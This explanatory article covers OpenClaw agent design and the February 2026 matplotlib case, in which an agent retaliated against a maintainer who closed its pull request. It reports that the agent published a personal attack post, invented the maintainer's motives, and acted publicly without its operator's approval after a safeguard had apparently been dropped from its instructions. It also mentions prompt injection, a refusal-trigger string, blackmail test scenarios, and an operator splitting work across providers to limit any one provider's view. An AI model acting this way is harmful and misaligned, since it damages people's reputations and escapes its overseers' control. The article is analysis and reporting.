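# Documented cases of language-model agents provoking human escalation

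## How an unsupervised agent comes to deal with strangers

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews code for the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he closed a code change it had submitted. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools such as email, a browser or a code account, so it can act without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and can stop it. Since late 2025 such agents have sent emails, posts, code and complaints to people who never agreed to deal with them. Some of those people have responded with anger, bans and new rules.

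### How a persistent agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To count as an autonomous agent under *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, a system must also keep state between interactions, plan several steps toward a goal set by the user, call outside tools to carry out the plan, and be free to act without approval at every step. A plain chatbot has neither the tools nor the lasting state.

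OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own machine, shows how the parts of an agent work together. Its documentation page *Agent loop* divides each run into stages. When a message comes in, the software assembles a context, which is all the text the model will see: base instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills, its standing files and the conversation so far. It then sends this context to the model. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model then writes either a reply or a structured request to use a particular tool with particular settings. If it requests a tool, the software intercepts the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model reads the longer text and again writes a reply or a request. Ordinary code carries out the requests, so the model never contacts a mail server directly. The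 model also can't factor in information missing from the context, such as who the recipient is or what happened last week.

A chatbot runs when a person sends it a message, but a persistent agent also runs on a timer. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an explainer from Bau Lab, a research group that runs such agents, lists three triggers for a run: an incoming message, a periodic wake-up and a scheduled one-off task. OpenClaw's developers called the wake-up a heartbeat. In the version described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, it comes every 30 minutes by default, or every hour under some Anthropic logins. A standing prompt tells the agent to read a checklist file, follow it, and return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Each heartbeat is a full turn of the agent's loop, but by default its closing message goes to nobody, so an agent can work through the night without notifying its operator.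 By late 2026 the developers had made heartbeats part of ordinary scheduled jobs. The standard check in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* still runs every half hour, but it now reports to the owner by direct message.

The model retains nothing between sessions, so plain-text files serve as its memory. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists them: a dated log for each day, a curated long-term file named MEMORY.md, and AGENTS.md for operating instructions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the default version of that last file, advises writing down decisions, lessons and mistakes, because anything unwritten is lost in a restart. In a new session, an agent that has offended someone knows only what these files record about the quarrel and what it finds by rereading the thread.

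SOUL.md is the file that gives the agent its character. It is loaded into the context in every session, and the agent may edit it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins by telling the model that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone", encourages it to hold opinions and to disagree, and ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve." It also asks the agent to tell the user about any change. An operator who never checks the file may be running an agent on text that someone else wrote or that the agent wrote itself. In a separate guide, OpenClaw's developers say the file should cover only voice and stance, recommend blunt rules over bland ones, and warn that the tone of public replies still has to suit the setting.

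The default files include some limits on dealing with outsiders. The SOUL.md template tells the agent to check before taking public or outbound actions that nobody requested, and AGENTS.md lists emails, tweets and public posts among the things to ask about first. AGENTS.md also lets the agent commit and push its own changes without asking, which conflicts with these limits if the repository is public, because pushing then publishes the changes. These limits are prompt instructions. The model may follow them, misread them or give more weight to other instructions, and the operator can delete them. OpenClaw also supports plugins that can block tool calls or cancel outgoing messages regardless of the model's reasoning, but the operator has to install them. The developers revise all these files often, so the current text shows the general design but may not match the wording any agent was given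 in February 2026.

### OpenClaw from November 2025 to January 2026

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project, a relay that let him give his computer instructions by WhatsApp. The project was soon called Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. It was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw at the end of that week. Steinberger announced the OpenClaw name on the project's blog, where he reported 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code. A star is a bookmark, so the figure measures attention rather than the number of running agents.

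Nobody has a reliable count of unsupervised agents. Moltbook, a social network for agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January, claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind those agents. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

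Where the software runs matters more to the people an agent contacts. An OpenClaw agent runs on its operator's laptop or rented server and can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or xAI, or a model on the same machine. A company that hosts an agent as a service can suspend it, but Shambaugh pointed out that no central body can shut down OpenClaw agents. He also observed that people start these agents and come back a week later to see what they have done. Steinberger's design makes this easy, and for many users it is the attraction.

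### Pull requests and the people who review them

Many of the strangers agents have dealt with are maintainers of open-source software. Anyone can read the code of such a project and propose an improvement by submitting a pull request, a page that shows the change line by line with room for discussion underneath. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads the change, checks that it works and is worth having, may ask for revisions, and then either merges it into the project or closes the request. Merging creates more work in the long run, because the project must then maintain the code. Maintainers routinely close pull requests from human contributors.

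Reviewing changes is slow, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing about the matplotlib episode, called it a "thankless task". It also matters, because matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and a bad change would reach many users. For most of the history of open source, the effort of writing a change limited how many reviewers had to read. A contributor who had spent an evening on a patch also probably cared about the result. An agent can produce a plausible change quickly and go on to the next project, but a person still has to read every submission, even if only to discover that it is worthless.

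Shambaugh reported a surge of low-quality contributions that strained the team's ability to keep up. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* divides these into AI output that people paste in under their own names and requests that agents submit themselves. Matplotlib responded by requiring any new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. Steinberger also complained, in his January announcement, of an "insane influx" of pull requests and issues to OpenClaw, and said that the project had outgrown what he could maintain alone. Both accounts are testimony, and neither man gives a count of hours, but they agree despite having opposite stakes in agents. Other fields also depend on unpaid checking. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* raises the same worry about a profession whose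 exams are run by volunteers.

Maintainers also review code to train new contributors. Projects label some easy tasks "good first issue" and leave them open for newcomers to learn on. The maintainer could often do the task faster alone, but spends the extra time in the hope of gaining a colleague. If an agent completes the task, even correctly, no newcomer can learn from it.

### Why a successful action can still fail

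The computer can report the result of most of what an agent does on it. A command runs or returns an error, and a test passes or fails. When the agent sends a message, the tool similarly confirms that the email went out or that the post is live. OpenClaw's software even treats a confirmed final reply, in the conversation that started a run, as the end of that run. But the message's effects also depend on who reads it, what they take it to mean, whom they tell, and what they do next, all of which happens after the tool reports success. The answer may arrive hours later, in a new session, or in a place where the agent never looks.

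People also differ from compilers in that they remember past interactions. An agent can repeat a failed command without harm and get the same error each time, but a person who ignored one unwanted email may report the third. A failure of foresight occurs when an agent acts without predicting how people will respond, or predicts it wrongly. This can happen even when the agent's technical work is flawless.

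A human response is an escalation when it is more serious than ignoring an agent or declining what it offers, which are both ordinary responses. The quickest form is public anger, in the thread itself or in posts that spread elsewhere. People may also complain to someone with authority over the agent or its operator, such as a platform's abuse team, or ban the agent's account. They may make a new rule, which also binds later contributors who had no part in the quarrel, including those who use AI tools with care. Legal action is hard when the operator is anonymous, because it needs a person or an organisation to answer for what happened. One act can draw several of these responses at once, and they need not come in order of severity.

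The term "escalation" means that people raised the stakes, whether or not the agent expected them to. It does not imply that either side was right. Some commenters on Shambaugh's post took the agent's side, and one wrote, with some hesitation, that the agent seemed to have been correct.

### How far to trust the word "autonomous"

Reports of these episodes tend to call the agent autonomous, but they use the word for acts with very different origins. An act is unprompted if the operator did not ask for anything like it. It is loosely prompted if the operator set a broad goal or a combative character and left the agent to choose what to do about it. It is directed if the operator ordered the act or supplied the words. These categories are not sharply separated, because a line in SOUL.md may shape an act weeks after it was written, and the agent may have written the line itself. Shambaugh, for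 example, could not tell whether the agent that attacked him had been given its interest in open source by the user or had written it into its own file.

A platform's autonomy rating is weak evidence of whether an agent acted on its own in a particular case. Li and colleagues use a scale from L1, where every action needs an instruction, to L5, where no human oversees anything. They rate OpenClaw as reaching L4, where an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from end to end. That rating describes what the software permits. An agent capable of L4 work can still publish a paragraph that its operator dictated, and that paragraph will look the same as one the agent wrote itself.

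Outsiders usually see only an agent's output, and their accounts tend to become more confident as they are repeated. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* described the matplotlib attacker as fully autonomous, citing Shambaugh. Shambaugh's opening summary does say that the agent acted autonomously, but he later writes only that "more than likely" no human told it to, which he inferred from how people generally use OpenClaw. Willison inferred that the agent used OpenClaw partly from the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile. The emoji are decent evidence about the software, but they don't show who wanted the post. One commenter was sure that a person was play-acting through a language model. That was also a guess, though not a foolish one, since even Moltbook, supposedly for agents only, at first had no way to check that a poster was an agent.

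Four kinds of record help show how an unsupervised agent comes to deal with strangers. Public logs, where an operator keeps them, can show an agent's steps as well as its results. They are most useful in open experiments such as AI Village, in which the nonprofit Sage lets several agents pursue open-ended goals with real internet and email access. GitHub repository histories show what each account did, to the minute, but not whether a person was typing. Recipients' reports are the best source for what arrived and how it felt to receive it, but they are weak evidence of the causes. Operators can say directly what instructions they gave, but they also have the most to lose from a damaging answer.

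The record that could settle most disputes is normally private. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts on the operator's machine and, if the version-control program git is present, sets up a new workspace so that the operator can track every edit to SOUL.md. Outsiders see these files only if the operator releases them, and they have to trust that the release is complete. Model providers hold a partial copy because the assembled context passes through their servers, but an operator can reduce what each provider holds by using several. In a later post, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, Shambaugh reports that the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked him described switching among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

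## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh himself proposed the code change behind the quarrel. In February 2026 he worked out that matplotlib could run slightly faster if it joined lists of numbers with a different function, and he described the change in issue #31130, an entry on the project's public to-do list. On 10 February a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted pull request #31132 to make the change. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent that went by MJ Rathbun and kept a blog about its work, so part of the record is in the agent's own words.

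### What the agent submitted

Matplotlib often turns two lists into a table with two columns, such as the horizontal and vertical positions of points on a line. The function it used, np.column_stack, copies the numbers alternately, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 are stored in memory as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. The proposed replacement, np.vstack().T, copies each list whole and then treats the rows as columns without moving any data. Copying whole lists can be faster, but the replacement is only safe if the lists have matching shapes.

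The agent missed that condition at first. In *First Open Source Contribution*, Rathbun (2026) described writing a script that replaced all 52 calls to the old function, across 20 files, and then opening the pull request. The project's automatic build failed almost immediately. One call joined a table of 19 rows and 3 columns to a plain list of 19 numbers. The old function adds such a list as a fourth column, but the new one tries to add it as a row, which fails because the table's rows have only 3 entries. The agent had not tested the change locally, which it listed among its mistakes.

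The agent then sorted the calls by the shapes of their inputs and cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the build passed. Malik's *When AI Fights Back*, a retelling for programmers that lists the pull request among its sources, gives three files rather than four, with nine lines added and nine removed. wrxd's *Matplotlib Performance Optimization* quotes a passage from the request about repairing an error in colors.py, which isn't one of Malik's three files. The agent may have repaired that file and later left it out.

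The benchmark that the agent cited showed the time for a call falling 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. A second measurement, for arrays that first have to be stretched to a common shape, showed a 24% reduction. Both sets of figures came from the original issue. Shambaugh wrote that he had found the improvement, described the solution and run the benchmarks himself, and that this took longer than making the change would have. The agent's own contribution was to work out which calls it could change safely, and Malik judged that it got this right.

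### Why Shambaugh closed it

In a one-line closing comment, Shambaugh wrote that the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". He had labeled the task "good first issue" so that a beginner could learn from it, and matplotlib's written rule on agents also supported his decision. A month later he told Actuarial Review that he had been lucky, because this agent announced what it was and didn't write like a human.

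Accounts differ on how quickly Shambaugh closed the request. In *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, an Ars Technica article that the site later withdrew, Edwards and Orland wrote that he closed it on sight. The agent later claimed that everything from its submission to its public attack took two hours. According to Malik, Shambaugh closed the request after forty minutes, and the agent posted its reply about five hours later, at 05:23 UTC on 11 February. That puts the closure at roughly 00:20 UTC, which was the evening of 10 February in the United States.

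Shambaugh's analysis of the account's activity supports this chronology. It found that the agent worked for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours in. If the attack went up at 05:23 UTC on Wednesday, the session would have begun around 21:20 on Tuesday and ended around 08:20 on Friday. Forty minutes is therefore the best figure for how long the request was open, and "on sight" is compatible with it if Shambaugh didn't see the request straight away. The agent's "two hours" is wrong by more than a factor of two, so its blog is unreliable on timing.

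The maintainers also came to doubt the change itself. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, ran the benchmark on arrays of many sizes and, by Malik's account, found a clear advantage only above about 3,000 elements. Antony Lee, a contributor, found that this threshold varied between machines. Shambaugh agreed that the gain was too fragile to be worth the effort, and said that the project would not have merged the code anyway.

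Malik writes that the maintainers closed the issue as "not planned" before the agent submitted anything. But Shambaugh's closing comment described the issue as one that a human might still take up, and he later said the decision came "in further discussion". Shambaugh's order of events is more likely.

A reader of his blog saw a contradiction. The reader argued that if the change was never worth merging, a human beginner would have wasted an evening on it too, and that a rejection on technical grounds might have avoided the whole affair. The first point is fair, because the project advertised a task and then decided against it. But the maintainers had not yet decided this when the request came in, and another reader pointed out that a beginner would at least have learned something from the review. It is also unknown whether the agent would have reacted any better to a technical rejection.

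### The post as an argument

The agent's 05:23 comment linked to a post on its own site, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh put the post's length at 1,100 words and Malik at 1,500. According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, searched his past matplotlib issues and pull requests, wrote and published the post, and linked to it from the closed pull request. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted that comment and posted a corrected one.

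The agent was right that Shambaugh closed the pull request because of who had submitted it, without reviewing the code. A contributor could reasonably have asked why. But the agent went on to claim that the decision was hypocritical, motivated by fear, and discriminatory.

The agent cited Shambaugh's own record to accuse him of hypocrisy. He had at least seven merged pull requests that made matplotlib faster, one of them by 25%, while the agent's pull request, with a 36% speedup, had been rejected. But Shambaugh would be a hypocrite only if he had exempted himself from a rule he applied to others. The rule reserved the task for beginners, and Shambaugh, who is not a beginner, had followed it by leaving the task undone. His earlier work shows that he cares about speed, which nobody disputed. Comparing the percentages doesn't support the charge either, because they describe different pieces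 of code, and Shambaugh himself had measured the 36%.

The agent had no evidence about Shambaugh's motives, so it invented them. It wrote that the submission had "threatened him" and attributed to him the thought "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" It also called him insecure and said he was protecting his "little fiefdom". The available evidence about Shambaugh suggests otherwise. He had been trying out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his own machine, and he told Actuarial Review that AI tools had made the maintainers' work faster and more fun. He may still have felt uneasy that evening, but the agent's argument depends on its guess about his motives, because without a bad motive he was just applying his project's rule.

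The last part of the post uses the language of civil rights. The agent called the closure prejudice and asked whether "gatekeepers" should decide who may contribute, or whether projects should judge code on its merits, "human or AI". That question leaves out the reason Shambaugh gave. His comment pointed to the discussion under issue #31130, where the maintainers had explained why they reserved the task. The post did mention that reason, in a passage that Edwards and Orland quote, but only to dismiss it by again guessing at his motives: "This isn't about learning. This is about control."

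Shambaugh later told Actuarial Review that turning away a class of people would be wrong, and that people should be free to protest against it with a complaint like this one. He didn't think the same standard could apply to a machine playing a role.

Shambaugh also objected that the agent had presented "hallucinated details", false statements that a language model produces as if they were fact. He doesn't list them in his first account, but the invented inner monologue is the clearest example in the passages he reproduced. He wrote that the agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The agent doesn't seem to have found anything damaging.

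### The thread after the link

The maintainers answered in the thread. Jody Klymak, one of matplotlib's developers, wrote, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Hoffmann explained to the agent at some length why the project keeps easy issues for newcomers and why code that takes little effort to produce burdens the few people who review it.

Shambaugh's reply was longer and surprisingly gentle. He told the agent that people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and that he would extend it "grace". He also told it that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was "wholly inappropriate" regardless of the written policy, and that it should first have commented to ask for an explanation. He said responsibility lay with whoever had deployed it. Such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he said he would hold off to see how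 the situation developed. He also asked agents to stop lobbying the project about its AI policy. He later explained that he wrote most of this for future agents that might read the page.

Other people then joined the thread. Shambaugh's closing comment drew more than 100 thumbs-up, and by 12 February the thread had 45 comments. Some commenters were serious, including one who thought that users gain more from a better library than from one whose easy tasks are reserved for people. Others treated the agent as a toy and tried prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read in the hope that it follows them. One of them told it to become a 22-year-old motorcycle enthusiast from South Korea. Someone reported the account to GitHub for a possible breach of its rules on automated accounts. The maintainer Thomas Caswell finally locked the thread to everyone except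 the project's collaborators.

Readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that some of the crowd had moved on to the agent's own pages and pasted all over them a test string that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. One of these readers wrote, "Frankly it's the humans who are scaring me most here." When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the affair, their safety filters often cut the conversation short, which he took as self-regulation by the AI companies. For Claude at least, the pasted string seems a likelier cause.

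Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to the agent's post rather than to his own account or the full thread. He concluded that the post had been effective because it was well made and few readers have time to check every claim. This is only his impression, and people who shared the agent's post may already have agreed with it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if readers knew the reason for the closure only from the agent's dismissive account. One commenter on his blog called the agent a victim. Another OpenClaw agent, Ember, commented there through its operator and sided with Shambaugh.

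### The apology

Later on 11 February, the agent apologised in the thread and in a new post. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves the text, which begins "I crossed a line". The agent called its response "personal and unfair", accepted that maintainers set limits for good reasons, and promised to read project policies before contributing and to write about the work rather than the people.

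The apology is short and would pass for a decent one from a human contributor. It is also vague about what it takes back. The agent refers to Shambaugh only as "a Matplotlib maintainer", although his name was in the title of the attack. It didn't withdraw the charge of hypocrisy or admit that it had made up his thoughts. Malik calls the post a retraction, but the attack stayed online, and Shambaugh was still seeing people arrive through direct links to it after the apology. Anyone who found the attack by searching for his name might not find the apology.

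The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the results. In a later comment on its own site, which Shambaugh quotes, it disputed that its operator was responsible, arguing that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. A person's apology is some evidence about their future conduct because they will remember making it, but this agent had to rely on its files for any reminder of its apology.

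### Shambaugh's account and the Ars Technica retraction

Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing his own account, which was circulating widely by 12 February. He wanted a strong response in place before the attack's version of events became established. He wasn't frightened for himself and called the sight of agents getting angry "almost endearing", but he wrote that "the appropriate emotional response is terror" because of what a similar attack could do to someone else.

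He worried mostly about readers who would never see the full thread. A person who googled his name might be confused by the post but could click through and work out what had happened, whereas a hiring department that asked a chatbot to assess him might simply be told that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. He also imagined an agent that did find something compromising, or made it up, and demanded money. On this point he cited tests in which Anthropic's models threatened to expose an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

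Part of this worry came true within days, but in a news article rather than a hiring department. The Ars Technica article by Edwards and Orland quoted Shambaugh repeatedly. The quotations from his reply in the thread were real, but he never wrote the ones attributed to his blog, including a sentence about how agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". Shambaugh's site blocks AI tools from reading it. He guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations and that it made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page.

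Ars pulled the story, and a staff member told readers on Friday, 13 February, that the site was investigating. Ars then admitted in a short statement that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 comments followed. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the full text and give the specific reason for withdrawing it, because a notice saying only that the story "did not meet our standards" could suggest that the attack had never happened, as some people had already concluded.

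Like Ars, Malik misquoted Shambaugh. Malik presents a sentence about the "enormous" potential of AI agents as the closing line of Shambaugh's post. Shambaugh wrote a similar but less enthusiastic sentence earlier in the post.

Shambaugh guessed that journalists at Ars had used a tool and not checked its output. No unsupervised agent was at fault there, and he drew a convincing contrast with his own case. Ars had a reputation to protect and its readers knew whom to blame, so it corrected the record within days. Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun, whose operator was still unknown and came forward only later, anonymously.

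### Whether "hit piece" and "coercion" are fair

Shambaugh calls the affair "first-of-its-kind" in his summary, but in the body of his post he says only that he didn't know of an earlier case outside a laboratory. Schneier (2026) shared the summary in *Malicious AI*, adding only the word "Interesting". The nearest parallel Malik gave was the xz-utils backdoor, in which people put social pressure on the maintainer of a widely used program. What was new in Shambaugh's case was that an agent applied the pressure. OpenClaw had been in wide use for only about two weeks, so there had been little time for earlier cases. It is therefore plausible that this was the first time an agent had pressured a maintainer in this way outside a laboratory. The claim also depends on the agent having acted on its own, which a reader of Schneier's blog said nobody could know without seeing the prompt.

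The charge of coercion is harder to sustain. Shambaugh wrote that he had been the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", by which he meant that an AI had tried to bully its way into the software. Some of the record supports him. The agent tagged him in the request he had closed, linked to the attack there, and told him to "judge the code, not the coder", which put pressure on a decision he could still have reversed.

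The agent's post is better described as retaliation than blackmail, because it punished a decision whether or not the decision then changed. A blackmailer threatens to publish unless the victim complies, but this agent published first and didn't offer to take the post down, or anything else, in exchange for compliance. Shambaugh didn't claim that it had blackmailed him, and raised blackmail as a danger from agents in general. By March, speaking to Actuarial Review, he described his own case as "retaliatory", "pretty sloppy" and a "baby" version of what might come.

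The maintainer called the post defamatory in February, but in March he said it was not libellous, because the untrue parts did him no material harm and the harsher parts would have been damning only if his decision had been directed at a person. One commenter on his blog thought even this took the matter too seriously, since he was quarrelling with software and there was "no one there". Another replied that this was the point, because the damage can be real even when there is no person behind the words.

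The AI Incident Database, which reprints Shambaugh's first account, uses "personalized accusatory blog post" rather than "hit piece" in its title for the case. The milder term fits the post's slight effect on Shambaugh, who knew what he was dealing with, and its material, which was mostly public code history. But it understates how hostile the agent's approach was. In its own account of the evening, the agent put the post under the heading "Counterattack", labelled its search of Shambaugh's history "Research the target", and called the result a takedown.

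## What caused the attack: instructions, supervision and the evidence of autonomy

Six days after the attack, MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. Shambaugh reproduced long passages of the statement along with the agent's SOUL.md, and these two documents are the main evidence about why the agent wrote what it did. Posting on that blog showed that the writer controlled the agent's accounts, but not that the statement is true.

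### The operator's statement

The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests. It had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's personal data. Because the operator switched between models from several providers, no single provider's logs are likely to hold a complete record of the agent's activity.

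The operator told the agent to create and manage its own scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions, finding new projects, submitting changes and answering issues. The agent also had standing orders to blog often about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When Shambaugh closed the pull request, the agent therefore already had a job that would bring his comment into its context and an order to write publicly about such things. A blog post about the closure was close to what the operator had asked for, although an attack was not.

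Most of the operator's direct messages were short, such as "any blog updates?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". That answer probably mattered more than anything else in the statement, because the agent had been bringing its dealings with strangers to its operator, and the operator told it to stop.

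The operator denied ordering an attack on Shambaugh's profile and denied reading the post before it went up. Between these denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly leaving out a "not". Taken literally, the sentence is a confession, but Shambaugh treats the passage as a denial. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and, by the operator's own account, did nothing else. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

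In its profile, *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent claimed "profound expertise" in scientific programming and an interest in earning cryptocurrency to pay for more computing. The operator did not mention money when describing the agent's "main scope", and the agent may have added that aim itself.

### What the SOUL.md contained

The published file is about a page of plain English. *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (skills421, 2026) includes a copy of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md from the same month, so readers can compare the two and see what had changed.

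| Matter | OpenClaw default, February 2026 | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | Permission to disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions", with an order to stop hedging |
| Opposition | No instruction | "Don't stand down" |
| Public actions | Care with anything public; ask first when in doubt | No instruction |
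| Limits | Four boundaries, on privacy and on messages to others | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

"Don't stand down" is the line most relevant to a rejection. According to the rest of the line, if the agent is right, it's right, and it shouldn't let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. The agent had a passing build and a benchmark that showed a 36% gain, so it had grounds to think it was right on the technical question. But Shambaugh had closed the request for a reason unrelated to the quality of the code, and the line has no exception for that kind of refusal. The agent could also use the line's wording to describe anyone who refuses it as a bully.

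The file's opening line about a programming god raises the agent's standing, which makes rejecting its code because it is an agent look more like an insult. Shambaugh found it easy to see how a model with these instructions would write a rant against someone who had rejected its code. He also quotes the blogger Theahura, who suspected that the lines about a programming god and free speech had prompted the attack but still considered the file "a very tame configuration".

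The line "Champion Free Speech" instructs the agent to support the First Amendment, which restricts the American government and has no bearing on whether a volunteer must accept a code change. A model with that line in its context could still treat a closed request as censorship and a blog post as the proper response.

The instruction to stop hedging could also cause harm, because an agent can only guess at a stranger's motives, and hedging shows readers that it is guessing. The attack post stated guesses about Shambaugh as fact. "Be resourceful", which is close to the default wording, is an instruction to check the context and search before asking for help. This is useful for fixing a bug, but in a quarrel it can lead the agent to look up the other person's history.

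In context, "call things out" means warning someone who is "about to do something dumb", and the same line recommends "charm over cruelty". The instruction suits an assistant talking to its user, but an agent that mostly writes to strangers can apply it to them.

The rule against being an asshole should have prevented the post, but it is so vague that a model presenting itself as the wronged party can write a takedown without flagging it as a violation. Two sentences later, the instructions permit everything the rule doesn't cover. The privacy rule also did little to protect Shambaugh, because the agent drew mostly on his public code history.

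The agent's instructions no longer included the default's advice to ask before acting externally, and that omission may matter as much as the added lines. The operator's replies had also discouraged the agent from asking. Even the narrower check in OpenClaw's current default, on public actions "nobody asked for", might not have stopped this post, since the operator had asked for a blog.

Lines in the file are easy to match to an outcome after the fact, and some don't match. The file includes "Brevity is mandatory", but the agent published more than a thousand words. One reader of Shambaugh's blog, Évelyne, doubted that the file explained the post at all, because the tone was so different from the agent's other writing. Another, Jeff, thought the agent was just imitating how people respond on the internet. If so, part of the cause is the model's training, not its instructions. To separate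 these causes, someone would have to run the same model on the same rejection many times, with and without each line. Because the operator habitually switched models, it is hard to know which one to run.

Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary MJ Rathbun's file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, which is text written to get around the refusals its developer trained into it. The file has none of the usual signs of one, such as layered role-play, fake system commands or strings of odd characters. Shambaugh had earlier written that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked for it on their websites. A reader signing as "ag" replied that nobody would ask for it in those terms. Someone who wanted the post would request an emotional response to discrimination, and a model might well comply. The lack of a jailbreak therefore shows that the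 post was easy to get, but someone may still have asked for it.

### Where the lines came from

Much of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md comes from the "Molty prompt", which OpenClaw's developers promote and include in their personality guide. The prompt contains eight edits that a user can paste into a conversation so that the agent rewrites its own SOUL.md. The edits on strong opinions, brevity, humour, calling things out and swearing all reappear in MJ Rathbun's file in nearly the same words, but with some pronouns changed. A one-sentence answer "is what I get" in the prompt and "is what you get!" in the file. An agent would make that kind of change if it carried out the edits and addressed the result to its user.

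The prompt also has an instruction to delete every rule that "sounds corporate" or could appear in an employee handbook. "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" could certainly appear in one. If the operator used this prompt, which was meant to create a livelier personality, the agent may have deleted its own main safeguard without the operator ever deciding to remove it. This is a guess about how the lines disappeared, but it fits the file better than deliberate sabotage does.

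The prompt may postdate the attack. *OpenClaw的班味儿太重?* (2026), a Chinese-language post on the forum Indie Hackers, shared it on 14 February, three days after the attack, and credited it to OpenClaw's author. The prompt may have circulated earlier, but if it didn't, the file the operator published can't be the one the agent was running when it attacked Shambaugh.

Neither the default nor the Molty prompt accounts for the god line, "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" or the rule that everything else is fair game. The operator said they didn't know when the two quoted lines had entered the file or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. This implies that the agent picked up some of its combativeness from other agents.

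Other agents' posts on Moltbook could influence how an agent behaves. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of behaviour on the site, explains that an agent that joins adds a task to its heartbeat checklist. Every 30 minutes it fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, which means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Other agents' text enters its context each time, but the influence of that text would last only if the agent wrote something into its own files. The instructions quoted in the study encourage sociability, with phrases such as "be the friend who shows up", so any push toward confrontation would have to come from the posts.

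The free-speech line misspells "1st ammendment", which counts against drift as its source because language models seldom make such mistakes unprompted. Shambaugh lists it with "Your a scientific programming God!" as having a distinctly human voice. It would be odd, though, for an operator to type that line and then have no idea where it came from. "Don't stand down" contains no such mistake, and either the operator or the agent could have written it.

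A history of edits could have settled the question of who wrote the agent's file. Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator published only a single version. The agent also published a copy, in a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which matches the operator's version except that it lacks the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration because the operator could post to the same blog. The agent remarked of the file's authorship, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

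### What the activity record shows

Shambaugh had asked publicly for help analysing the account's behaviour, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to do it. Shambaugh applied an extended version of the method to a fuller set of GitHub data and found that the account was active at regular intervals through all three nights of the 59-hour stretch. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but he thought the results reflected the habits of American users more than the agent's, because much of the activity was in reply to other people.

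A person working alone by hand could not plausibly have kept this up, so the record is good evidence that software was running the account. It is not enough to show that the agent was acting autonomously, although Shambaugh took it as good evidence of that. An agent running by itself can receive a message at any moment, carry out the order and go back to its scheduled jobs, and the GitHub record would look the same. Shambaugh acknowledged in the same post that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

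According to Malik's chronology, the agent replied about five hours after the closure. It may simply have checked its mentions at long intervals, but it also had plenty of time to report the closure to an operator and get an answer.

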